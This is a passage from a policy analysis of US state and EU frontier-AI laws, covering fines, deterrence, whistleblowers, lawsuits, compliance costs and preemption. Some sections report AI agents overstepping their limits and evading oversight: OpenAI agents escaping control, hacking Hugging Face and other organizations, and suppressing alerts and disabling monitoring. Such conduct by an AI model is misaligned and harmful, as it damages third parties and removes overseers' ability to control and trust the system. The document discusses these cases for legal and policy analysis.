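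New York and Illinois cap penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In all three states the attorney general brings the case, and none of the laws lets individuals or companies sue under it (a private right of action). If the chatbot helped someone release a toxin, the victims couldn't use these laws to sue the developer for skipping its trial and would have to rely on ordinary injury law.

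There is a reasonable case for letting only attorneys general enforce these statutes, because private plaintiffs could file many speculative suits over terms that nobody has yet interpreted, such as "materially increased catastrophic risk". But this leaves enforcement to three elected officials with a lot of other work. If an attorney general is short of staff or friendly to the industry, nobody else can bring the case in that state.

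The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines cover breaches of the AI Act's duties and refusals to hand over documents or give access to a model. The Commission can also make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. SB 53 has no comparable power, although the proposed ASSURE Act would add emergency orders.

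### Would the fines deter anyone?

The economist Gary Becker analyzed lawbreaking as a gamble in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). On this view, a fine deters a company that cares only about money if the size of the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company gains by breaking the law.

Suppose the trial would delay the chatbot's launch by a month and cost the developer $20 million in lost profit. If the developer skips the trial, there is a 30% chance that officials find out, a 50% chance that they then sue, and a 60% chance that they win. Multiplying these gives a 9% chance of a fine. The table assumes the maximum fine for one violation and, for simplicity, treats one euro as one dollar.

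| Rule | Maximum fine | Expected fine at 9% | Chance of a fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $90,000 | Impossible |
| New York or Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | $270,000 | Impossible |
| EU, company with $1 billion in turnover | $30 million | $2.7 million | 67% |
| EU, company with $10 billion in turnover | $300 million | $27 million | 6.7% |
| EU, company with $40 billion in turnover | $1.2 billion | $108 million | 1.7% |

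The American fines would not deter this developer even if it were certain to be caught. A repeat offender that lost in all three states would pay at most $7 million for one skipped trial and still come out $13 million ahead. Prosecutors could try to count several violations, for example by treating a false claim in the transparency report as a separate one. But at a 9% chance of a fine, California would need more than 220 violations to make skipping the trial unprofitable.

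A fine based on turnover also grows with a company's incentive to break the law. The $20 million cost of delay is 0.2% of turnover for the company with $10 billion. If the same delay cost the company with $40 billion four times as much, or $80 million, the chance of a fine needed to deter it would still be 6.7%, because the maximum fine would also be four times as large. California's maximum would stay at $1 million. But regulators rarely impose the maximum. If the Commission fined the $10 billion company a tenth of the maximum, the chance of a fine would have to exceed 67%.

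The states could strengthen enforcement by raising their caps on fines, but this could backfire for the duty of developers to follow their own frameworks. If breaking a promise in its framework cost a company 3% of turnover, a careful lawyer would advise it to promise almost nothing. Developers can't weaken the audit and reporting duties this way, because the legislature wrote their terms. Much larger fines would therefore suit those duties better than the framework duty, unless the law also sets minimum contents for the framework.

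### What the calculation leaves out

The largest omission is probably reputation. Customers can leave as soon as a breach becomes public, whether or not anybody sues. In the example, where the chance of discovery is 30%, losing about $67 million in business would be enough to deter the developer without any fine. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) described the attack as costing OpenAI millions, but also noted that many people praised the company's candor. Such praise gives companies a reason to admit problems before somebody else reveals them.

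A court order can also cost much more than a fine. If a month's delay costs the developer $20 million, a six-month halt would cost about $120 million. A 9% chance of such an order therefore has an expected cost of $10.8 million, which is 120 times the expected California fine. Investors matter too, because a company that needs billions of dollars for computing can't risk looking reckless to its lenders.

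If the chatbot contributes to a disaster, the developer may also have to compensate the victims. But a company can't pay more than it has, so liability is a weaker deterrent against the worst outcomes. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

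### Employees who report breaches

Employees may be the only people who know that a developer skipped a trial. If 40 employees know, and each has a 2% chance of telling the state, the chance that at least one does is about 55%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one tells rises to 87%. If only three people know, the same protection raises it from 6% to 14%. These figures unrealistically assume that each person decides independently, but protecting employees should do most to expose breaches that many people have to know about.

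SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers also can't use contracts to prevent these reports. An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that the report contributed to the developer's action. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter.

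SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The biologist who runs the trials should qualify, but a salesperson who sees the email canceling one probably won't. California's general whistleblower law protects the salesperson for reporting a violation, but apparently not for reporting a danger that breaks no law. SB 53's protections are unusually broad in another respect, because they apply to dangers from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including very capable ones trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

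New York and Illinois have general whistleblower laws that protect employees in any job who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. The salesperson would therefore be better protected in either state. New York's law also covers former employees and independent contractors, but it normally requires people to try to alert the employer before they go to the government. Illinois protects reports made in good faith, while California and New York require the employee's belief to be reasonable. Neither general law requires companies to run an anonymous reporting channel, as California does.

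Under SB 53, whether an employee's disclosure is protected depends partly on who receives it. The law protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the authority to deal with the problem, but it doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies.

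OpenAI may have had good grounds, and a company can't let every employee decide which secrets to share. But the case could make other employees more cautious with evaluators, who depend on frank conversations with staff. A legislature could reduce the problem by protecting disclosures to any auditor or evaluator who has a duty of confidentiality to the company.

SB 53 also offers whistleblowers no reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with more than $1 million in sanctions. Thirty percent of California's maximum fine would be $300,000, which is not much for an AI researcher who might never work at a leading company again.

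### How a voluntary statement gains legal force

A company can face a lawsuit for breaking a safety promise it made voluntarily. For example, even if no law required the chatbot's developer to have a framework, it could be sued if it announced on its website that it runs a trial with 200 novices before every release and then skipped a trial.

A state could sue an AI company over a statement about its chatbot under the state's consumer-protection law, which typically bans deceptive business practices. The state would argue that the statement was likely to mislead people, and usually wouldn't have to prove that the chatbot had hurt anybody. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, partly on this basis. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI* accuses them of falsely assuring users that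 ChatGPT was safe. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and is also suing for negligence, misrepresentation and public nuisance.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used the same idea against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Facebook settled such a case in 2012 by accepting an order about its future conduct. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating that order. A voluntary promise thus led to an enforceable order, and then to a fine thousands of times the maximum under SB 53. Duball mentions reports that the FTC is now investigating OpenAI and other AI developers.

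Investors can sue if a false statement about safety misled them and they lost money when the truth came out. For most statements, they have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. An honest mistake can be enough if the statement appears in the documents a company files when it first sells shares to the public. Statements written for customers can also lead to fraud claims. In 2024, a judge let the SEC pursue one against the software company SolarWinds over a security statement on its website. The judge rejected most of the agency's other claims, and the SEC dropped the case in 2025, so it remains a limited precedent.

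Someone injured by the chatbot could sue for negligence. The developer's promise to run a trial would be useful evidence that it thought the trial necessary, though it wouldn't settle what a careful developer should do. Courts also recognize "negligent undertaking", in which someone volunteers to protect others and does it carelessly, making them less safe or leading them to rely on the protection. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes this claim alongside product liability and ordinary negligence. In a catastrophic case, the hard part would be proving causation, since the victims would have to show that the trial would have revealed the problem and that the developer would have acted on it.

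All of these routes work better against precise promises than vague ones. Courts often dismiss phrases such as "we take safety seriously" as salesmanship, so a company with no duty to disclose can protect itself by saying very little. SB 53 makes that harder for large developers by listing topics they must cover.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30 (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). MLex (2026) had already reported in August that Alabama had issued its own subpoena and that 15 Republican attorneys general had sent a letter about preserving documents. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, told MLex that transparency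 should ideally come before a serious incident and not "after the fact".

In the lawsuit he filed on November 16, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoena with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If these figures are right, the subpoena produced few details but revealed dozens of incidents that OpenAI had not made public.

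The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights the public shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

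SB 53 isn't among the grounds named in the complaint's caption or the main press accounts. It could still enter the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful practice. SB 53 also expressly leaves other legal duties and remedies in place.

Bonta had good reasons to rely on the older laws. The state's emergency office had said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, and SB 53 provides only for a fine. He is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation.

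The $2,500 penalty is far smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but a court can count a very large number of violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted about 275,000 violations at $1,250 each, for a total of about $344 million, and the appeals court struck some of them, leaving roughly 240,000. Offsetting the $20 million gain from the skipped trial would take 8,000 penalties of $2,500. A court could plausibly reach that number by counting each misleading message to a customer, but not by counting each skipped test.

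The outcome of the nuisance claim is harder to predict. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint manufacturers liable for promoting lead paint for homes despite knowing it was dangerous, and they later settled for $305 million. Oklahoma's supreme court, however, rejected a similar theory in 2021 and threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. OpenAI could also argue that a risk of future cyberattacks doesn't yet interfere with anyone's rights. But *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the state's claim that agents got into dozens of other organizations' systems and reached some employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

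OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. That effort wouldn't excuse a misleading statement, but if the state sues the company that has published the most about its accidents, other companies may decide to publish less. This concern is weaker if OpenAI left out more than 50 incidents.

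The case is still at an early stage, with no ruling reported by early December. Bonta repeated his accusations in his newsletter on November 22, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Private suits

Private groups have also gone to court, although SB 53 gives them no right to sue. In September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, asking for a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) explains that the suit relies on California's computer crime law. The suit also cites a state law, in effect since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defense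 that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

On November 12, four nonprofits, including Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. They are seeking a court order rather than damages. Neither this suit nor LASST's is a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same injury. A class action over the Hugging Face attack would be hard to bring, because few members of the public can show that the attack harmed them.

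A private plaintiff, including a nonprofit, can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if it lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. California's supreme court made this easier for organizations in 2023, when it held that having to divert staff time to respond to the practice can qualify as such a loss. The court has also allowed private plaintiffs to use this law to sue over violations of statutes they can't enforce directly, so someone may eventually try to enforce SB 53 this way. Private plaintiffs could get an injunction or their money back, but only the attorney general could collect SB 53's fines.

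## Compliance cost and flexibility

Every developer covered by these laws has to pay for compliance, though most developers will never be fined. Compliance requires spending on staff, auditors and filings in several jurisdictions. Other effects are harder to budget for, such as lost profit when a release is late, or a greater risk of theft when more people can see a developer's secrets.

### What compliance costs

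Estimates of what the American frontier laws cost a developer are scarce and rough. In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a generally pro-market think tank, asked several language models to read New York's RAISE bill and estimate how much work it would create. Their estimates ranged from about 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in later years. At $200 an hour, 2,800 hours would cost $560,000, or about 0.1% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold. The models had no compliance records to work from, and the legislature has since amended the act. The estimates also cover only paperwork and exclude testing, which may cost far more.

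The best-known cost estimates for the EU AI Act cover a different part of it, the rules for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that these rules would cost about €29,000 a year for a product that cost €170,000 to develop, an overhead of 17%. A company without a quality management system would need to spend another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the study to argue that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Some members of Renda's team objected that the 17% was a maximum, for companies that did none of the required work already, and that it applied only to high-risk systems.

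Neither figure is much use for estimating compliance costs for frontier models, because legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later. Applying the 17% to a model that cost $1 billion to train would give $170 million, which is unrealistic because the work of writing a risk report doesn't grow in proportion to training costs.

Complying with the American laws is probably cheap for leading developers because the laws require little that those developers weren't already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. A developer that already publishes a framework and a system card pays mainly for lawyers to check them. A law that required the biology chatbot's developer to run its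 trial with novices would be far more expensive to comply with, but it would also accomplish more.

A late release can cost far more than paperwork. In the earlier example, the trial delayed the chatbot by a month and cost $20 million in profit. The state laws don't impose a waiting period, since a developer needs no approval and can publish its transparency report on the day of release. Delays come from testing or from a company's doubts about whether a release is legal.

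*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research group GovAI, looked for delays in 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. The study tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them.

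Few of these delays kept Europeans from the best model available. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the top-ranked model, although developers could build on it from the start. The UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model.

The government can also delay a model's release without a statute. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors stronger rules, reports in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that in June 2026 the Trump administration in effect stopped Anthropic from deploying its Mythos-class models freely and requested a temporary delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. Companies can plan for a published rule much more easily than for a White House request.

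Compliance can also expose a developer's secrets. Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train, a theft would cost its developer that sum, and each outside body with access to the weights adds a 0.1% chance of theft. One auditor then adds $1 million in expected losses, and four bodies add about $4 million. These figures are invented and leave out the harm a thief could do to others. Most duties in these laws involve documents, which are less valuable than weights, but a report describing an unfixed flaw would also help an attacker. On-site inspections create less of this risk than sending copies to several governments.

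The last cost is duplication. One serious incident could require reports to California, New York, two Illinois offices and the EU, each with its own form and some with different deadlines. The cost of duplication depends more on how different the rules are than on how many there are. Suppose complying with the first state law takes 2,000 hours a year, each close copy adds 200, and each law with its own definitions and forms adds 1,200. Fifty near-identical laws would take 11,800 hours a year, or about $2.4 million at $200 an hour. Fifty different laws would take 60,800 hours, or about $12.2 million. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, those costs would be about 0.5% and 2.4% of revenue.

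### Why fixed costs fall hardest on smaller companies

American accounting rules offer the best evidence on what a compulsory audit costs companies of different sizes. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and requires larger companies' auditors to check those controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) first estimated the cost at about $91,000 a year per company. A later survey of 217 companies by Financial Executives International, an association of finance officers, found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. The SEC's estimate was far too low, even allowing for the fact that it left out the auditor's fee and that the surveyed companies were large.

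Among companies that had complied with section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, smaller ones paid their auditors much more in proportion to their size. In 2004, the median was 1.14% of revenue for companies worth $75 million or less and 0.13% for those worth more than $1 billion (Government Accountability Office, 2006). Peter Iliev (2010) compared companies on either side of a $75 million cutoff, below which companies could delay compliance. He found that the rule made companies report their earnings more cautiously, as Congress intended, but reduced the market value of small companies overall.

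An audit of the biology chatbot's developer would have the same problem. Suppose the auditor needs eight people for four months, at $450,000 a year each, which comes to $1.2 million. Computing and the developer's staff time bring the total to $2 million.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Audit cost as a share of revenue | Time needed to earn $2 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 4% | 15 days |
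| $500 million | 0.4% | 35 hours |
| $20 billion | 0.01% | 53 minutes |

A larger company is more complicated to audit, so its audit would probably cost more. But even if the $20 billion company paid $20 million, that would be 0.1% of its revenue, a fortieth of the percentage the smallest company would pay.

A $500 million revenue threshold spares the smallest companies this expense, but it exempts them from the audit even though some of their models may be as dangerous as any others. Revenue isn't a very good measure of ability to pay, either. A startup with $50 million in revenue and $3 billion from investors could easily afford $2 million, while a company with the same revenue but without that funding might have to lay off several engineers.

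Thresholds can also change how companies behave. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* relays a concern that companies will stay just below the computing threshold or arrange their business to avoid crossing the revenue line. Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman (2009) found similar behavior under Sarbanes-Oxley, where some small companies deliberately stayed small to remain exempt, for instance by investing less and paying out more to shareholders. A fast-growing AI developer would be foolish to turn away customers to save $2 million, but it could much more easily train a model just below the computing threshold.

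Computing thresholds can miss efficiently trained models, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes, but they can also cover too many models. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, has warned about mislabeling harmless systems as risky, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. Lowering the threshold would worsen this problem because a broad definition burdens fairly benign models, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) notes.

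Exempting smaller companies can also cost them money. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) estimated that small companies exempt from the auditor's check under section 404 saved $388 million in audit fees over eight years, but that some lost about $719 million in earnings because they didn't fix weak controls. An AI developer that skips an audit might likewise miss a problem it would want to know about.

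Sharing the cost of audits would reduce the burden on small companies without exempting them. If the three companies in the table split the $6 million cost of three audits in proportion to revenue, each would pay about 0.03% of its revenue, or roughly $15,000, $146,000 and $5.8 million. The largest company would object, with some justification, to paying for its rivals' audits, but it would also lose the most if a rival's accident turned the public against AI.

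### Rules about actions, results and plans

Costs also depend on the kind of rule a legislature writes. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer distinguished rules by the stage of a company's work they apply to. A law can prescribe the planning a company must do, the actions it must take, or the results it must achieve.

For the biology chatbot, a rule about actions might require a particular filter on questions about dangerous viruses. A rule about results might require that novices using the chatbot do no more than 10 percentage points better than novices using a search engine. A planning rule would require the developer to look for ways the chatbot could help someone make a weapon, decide how to prevent them, and write this down.

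Coglianese and Lazer argued that the best choice depends on how similar the companies are and how well regulators can measure results.

| | Regulators can measure results at reasonable cost | Regulators can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies are alike** | Prescribe actions or results | Prescribe actions |
| **Companies differ a lot** | Prescribe results | Require planning |

If companies are alike, an action that works for one will probably work for the rest, so the regulator has to find the right action only once. If they differ but results are easy to measure, as with a factory's emissions, each company can find its own cheapest way to meet the limit. Planning rules are for cases where companies differ and results are hard to measure. Food safety is one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples. A fish processor and a juice maker have different hazards, and an inspector can't test every package,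 so the law makes each company identify and control the points where its food could become contaminated.

The state AI laws are mostly planning rules, and SB 53 goes further than some by requiring developers to carry out their plans as well as write them. Such rules are weak when a company plans in bad faith, so a regulator has to be able to judge the plan and check how the company carried it out. This takes more skill than checking a measurement.

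There is some evidence that planning rules work. Lori Bennear (2007) studied American states that required factories to plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals, often without requiring them to carry out the plans. Factories in those states cut their reported releases by roughly 30% more than similar factories elsewhere. But the effect lasted only about six years, perhaps because managers had by then made the easy improvements. Factories also had figures for their releases, so they could tell whether a plan was working, which the developer of a chatbot often can't do.

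### From principles to rules

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) addressed the closely related question of how specific each requirement for frontier AI should be. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule, while an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. Drivers know in advance whether they are obeying the speed limit, and the police can check with a camera. The principle adapts to fog and ice, but drivers and police may disagree about what it requires.

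Schuett and colleagues propose four questions for deciding how specific a requirement can be: how well people understand the risk, whether they know which behavior would reduce it, how much companies need legal certainty, and whether companies' interests match the public's. A specific rule makes sense if the risk and the remedy are both clear. If companies' interests conflict with the public's, the law needs either more specific rules or closer supervision of how companies interpret broad principles.

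Legislatures are usually the slowest to change a requirement, so they should leave details that need frequent updating to regulators or standards bodies, provided those organizations have the expertise and someone can oversee them.

In 2024, Schuett and colleagues recommended starting mainly with principles, such as a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and moving toward rules as good practice emerged. They judged that the risks were poorly understood, that many safety practices were new, and that companies held most of the expertise. They acknowledged that American nuclear regulation had instead moved from detailed rules toward principles. But nuclear regulators began with more expertise than the industry, because the military had developed the technology.

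Schuett and colleagues' case for principles-based regulation depends on a strong regulator. They wanted officials to have investigative powers, enough expertise to judge companies' safety arguments, and authority to correct inadequate practices, with outside auditors as a further check. They thought regulators might even need to be permanently based in developers' offices. California adopted much of this flexibility but little of the supervision, letting developers choose their own safeguards without giving any official the power to reject a weak framework. The EU is closer to their proposal, with broad duties and an AI Office that can challenge a company's judgment.

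The assumption that large developers can cope with legal uncertainty is also somewhat doubtful. OpenAI can afford lawyers, but the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that a company can interpret an unclear requirement in the way that suits it.

### Weights, thresholds and incident reports

Securing model weights is a good candidate for fairly specific rules. A company may never learn that someone copied its weights, so regulators can't rely on measuring thefts. The few companies with very valuable weights also run similar data centers and worry about the same thieves. Under these conditions, Coglianese and Lazer's account favors prescribing actions, such as having two people approve any copying of the weights and logging everyone who gains access. The government could also hire a team to try to steal the weights, which would give some measure of how secure they are.

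Schuett and colleagues place weight security in the middle of their range from broad principles to specific rules. Security depends on many details of a company's systems, and nobody is sure how well some defenses against AI-specific attacks work. But national security agencies know a great deal about stopping foreign spies, including things they can't publish, and experts have already written fairly prescriptive guidelines. SB 53 only requires developers to describe their security practices and follow them, so its security requirement seems vaguer than it needs to be.

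Capability thresholds are much harder to specify. The outcome that matters is a catastrophe, which nobody can wait to measure, so tests serve as a proxy. But Schuett and colleagues note that drawing out a model's full abilities is a difficult skill that differs from model to model, and that a developer's own staff are usually best at it. They also found that experts disagree widely about which safeguards each capability calls for. Both accounts therefore support letting developers make the plans and having someone oversee them.

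Setting a threshold, though, requires two decisions. For the chatbot, these are how to measure the help it gives novices and whether 10 percentage points is too much. The developer probably knows most about the measurement, but it has no special knowledge of how much risk the public should bear, and it earns more if the threshold is lenient. A law could let the developer design the test and still let a regulator reject the threshold.

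Rules for incident reporting can be more specific than rules for disclosure or external audits. Any company can fill in the same form by the same deadline, and an official can check that it was filed on time without understanding the model. Schuett and colleagues favor specific reporting rules because governments know roughly which information they need and companies have reasons to withhold it.

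A precise rule can still cover the wrong events. California's definition of a critical safety incident specifies which injuries count, but state officials concluded that it didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face. Schuett and colleagues warn that rules often cover too much or too little. A general clause for similarly serious events would help, but it would bring back some uncertainty about what to report.

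### Keeping a binding law adaptable

Lawmakers can make a duty binding without fixing every detail for years. The most common method is to write a general duty into the statute and leave the details to an outside standard, which experts can revise without a new vote. In the EU, a company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to have complied, but it can also comply in other ways. Standards bodies can be slow, however, and Europe's missed an April 2025 deadline for standards on high-risk AI systems. Companies also supply many of the experts who write standards, so Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators keep the power to decide whether following a given standard is enough.

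Regular revision is another way to keep rules flexible. SB 53 requires each framework to be reviewed yearly and to state what would trigger an update, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The state revises its own definitions more slowly, because changes recommended by the Department of Technology take effect only if the legislature adopts them, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight.

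If the department recommended a lower computing threshold on January 1, 2027, and the legislature passed it that September, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. If training became three times as efficient in the meantime, a model that once needed 10^26 operations would need only about 3.3 × 10^25, and the new threshold might already be too high. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. California could adopt a limited version of this by letting the department move the threshold within a range the legislature had approved.

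An expiry date forces lawmakers to review a law, which helps if its assumptions may soon be wrong. But a useful law can lapse because lawmakers are busy or deadlocked. In July 2023, the US government lost its authority to inspect security at high-risk chemical plants because Congress hadn't renewed the program. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but one senator blocked the bill. AI lawmakers could avoid this by making the numbers in a law expire while keeping the duties. For example, if the legislature hadn't reviewed the computing threshold after two years, the department's recommended figure could apply automatically.

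Governments can also reduce duplication by accepting one another's filings. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies California's. New York and Illinois could similarly accept a copy of a report filed in California, or all three could use one form. This would save a small developer more, relative to its revenue, than a large one. It would be risky only if a state had to accept a weaker filing, since developers would then file in the state that required the least information.

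*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, recommends that states keep their definitions aligned by following the same national and international standards. It contrasts California's approach with a Michigan bill that has no computing threshold and would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

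### Is transparency enough to start with?

Supporters of the state laws disagree about how much the laws should require. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The computing threshold became outdated within a year of taking effect, which supports his argument. If the laws had required a badly chosen biology test, it could have become outdated just as quickly, and developers would still have had to run it.

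Ziosi and colleagues also want to start with disclosure, but they treat it mainly as a way to collect evidence for later laws. In their Carnegie report, they call for stronger outside evaluation and for governments to receive enough information about serious incidents. They also say California will have to respond to the possibility that AI could fully automate AI research and so improve itself very quickly. In the meantime, the federal government could learn from California's experience.

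ARI gives the strongest reply to both. It argues that no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It also says that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, and that no external standard prevented this. Transparency lets the public see a company lower its standards but gives no one the power to stop it. A further problem with the Carnegie approach is that the evidence may never become available. California's reporting duty apparently missed the most serious incidents of its first year, and officials keep many of the other documents confidential.

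Defenders of transparency can fairly ask who would decide what is adequate. If a court decides after an accident, developers won't know in advance what the law requires, which was much of Governor Hochul's objection to New York's original bill. If a regulator decides beforehand, it needs people who understand frontier models, and too few of them work in government. This is a good reason to build up a regulator before giving it broad powers, but not to let companies judge themselves indefinitely, which the Carnegie report doesn't propose.

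### State laws and federal preemption

The technology industry's main objection is to rules that differ between states. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that the United States has already learned from other digital technologies that a patchwork is costly, confusing and self-defeating. He wants a single federal statute that would preempt, or displace, state law.

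So far, the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois are fairly similar, with nearly the same definitions. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as global companies did with Europe's data protection law. If they do, each additional similar law will add little cost.

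Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gives a better version of the objection in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*. He argues that if companies follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, one or two large states end up making policy for the whole country. People in Texas can't vote out California's legislators. Thierer also cites more than 1,000 pending AI bills, but this evidence is less persuasive because most bills never pass and few concern frontier models.

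Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) make a constitutional version of this argument in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. They argue that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. Courts can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, and Perault and Ramaswamy say proposals in California and New York risk failing this test.

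In 2023 the Supreme Court made it harder to challenge state laws for imposing costs on other states. It upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states bear most of the cost. It is also hard to separate the local benefits of a frontier AI law from its benefits to other states, since a biological weapon made in one state could kill people in all of them. That supports state action if Congress does nothing, but it supports a good federal law even more strongly.

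The leading federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a discussion draft in June 2026. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes a 269-page draft that would require large frontier developers to write and carry out risk plans before releasing new models, and to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget. The draft would also bar states from regulating AI model development for three years.

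The federal draft resembles the state laws, but according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it changes the definition of a critical safety incident and the penalties, and adds a revenue threshold for "frontier developers". The state laws give these developers light duties regardless of revenue, so a well-funded startup with low revenue might have no duties under the draft.

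DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could preempt all three state frontier laws. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, Illinois's compulsory audits might be delayed from January 2028 to mid-2030. State laws that don't specifically regulate model development, such as the consumer-protection law California is using against OpenAI, would be more likely to survive.

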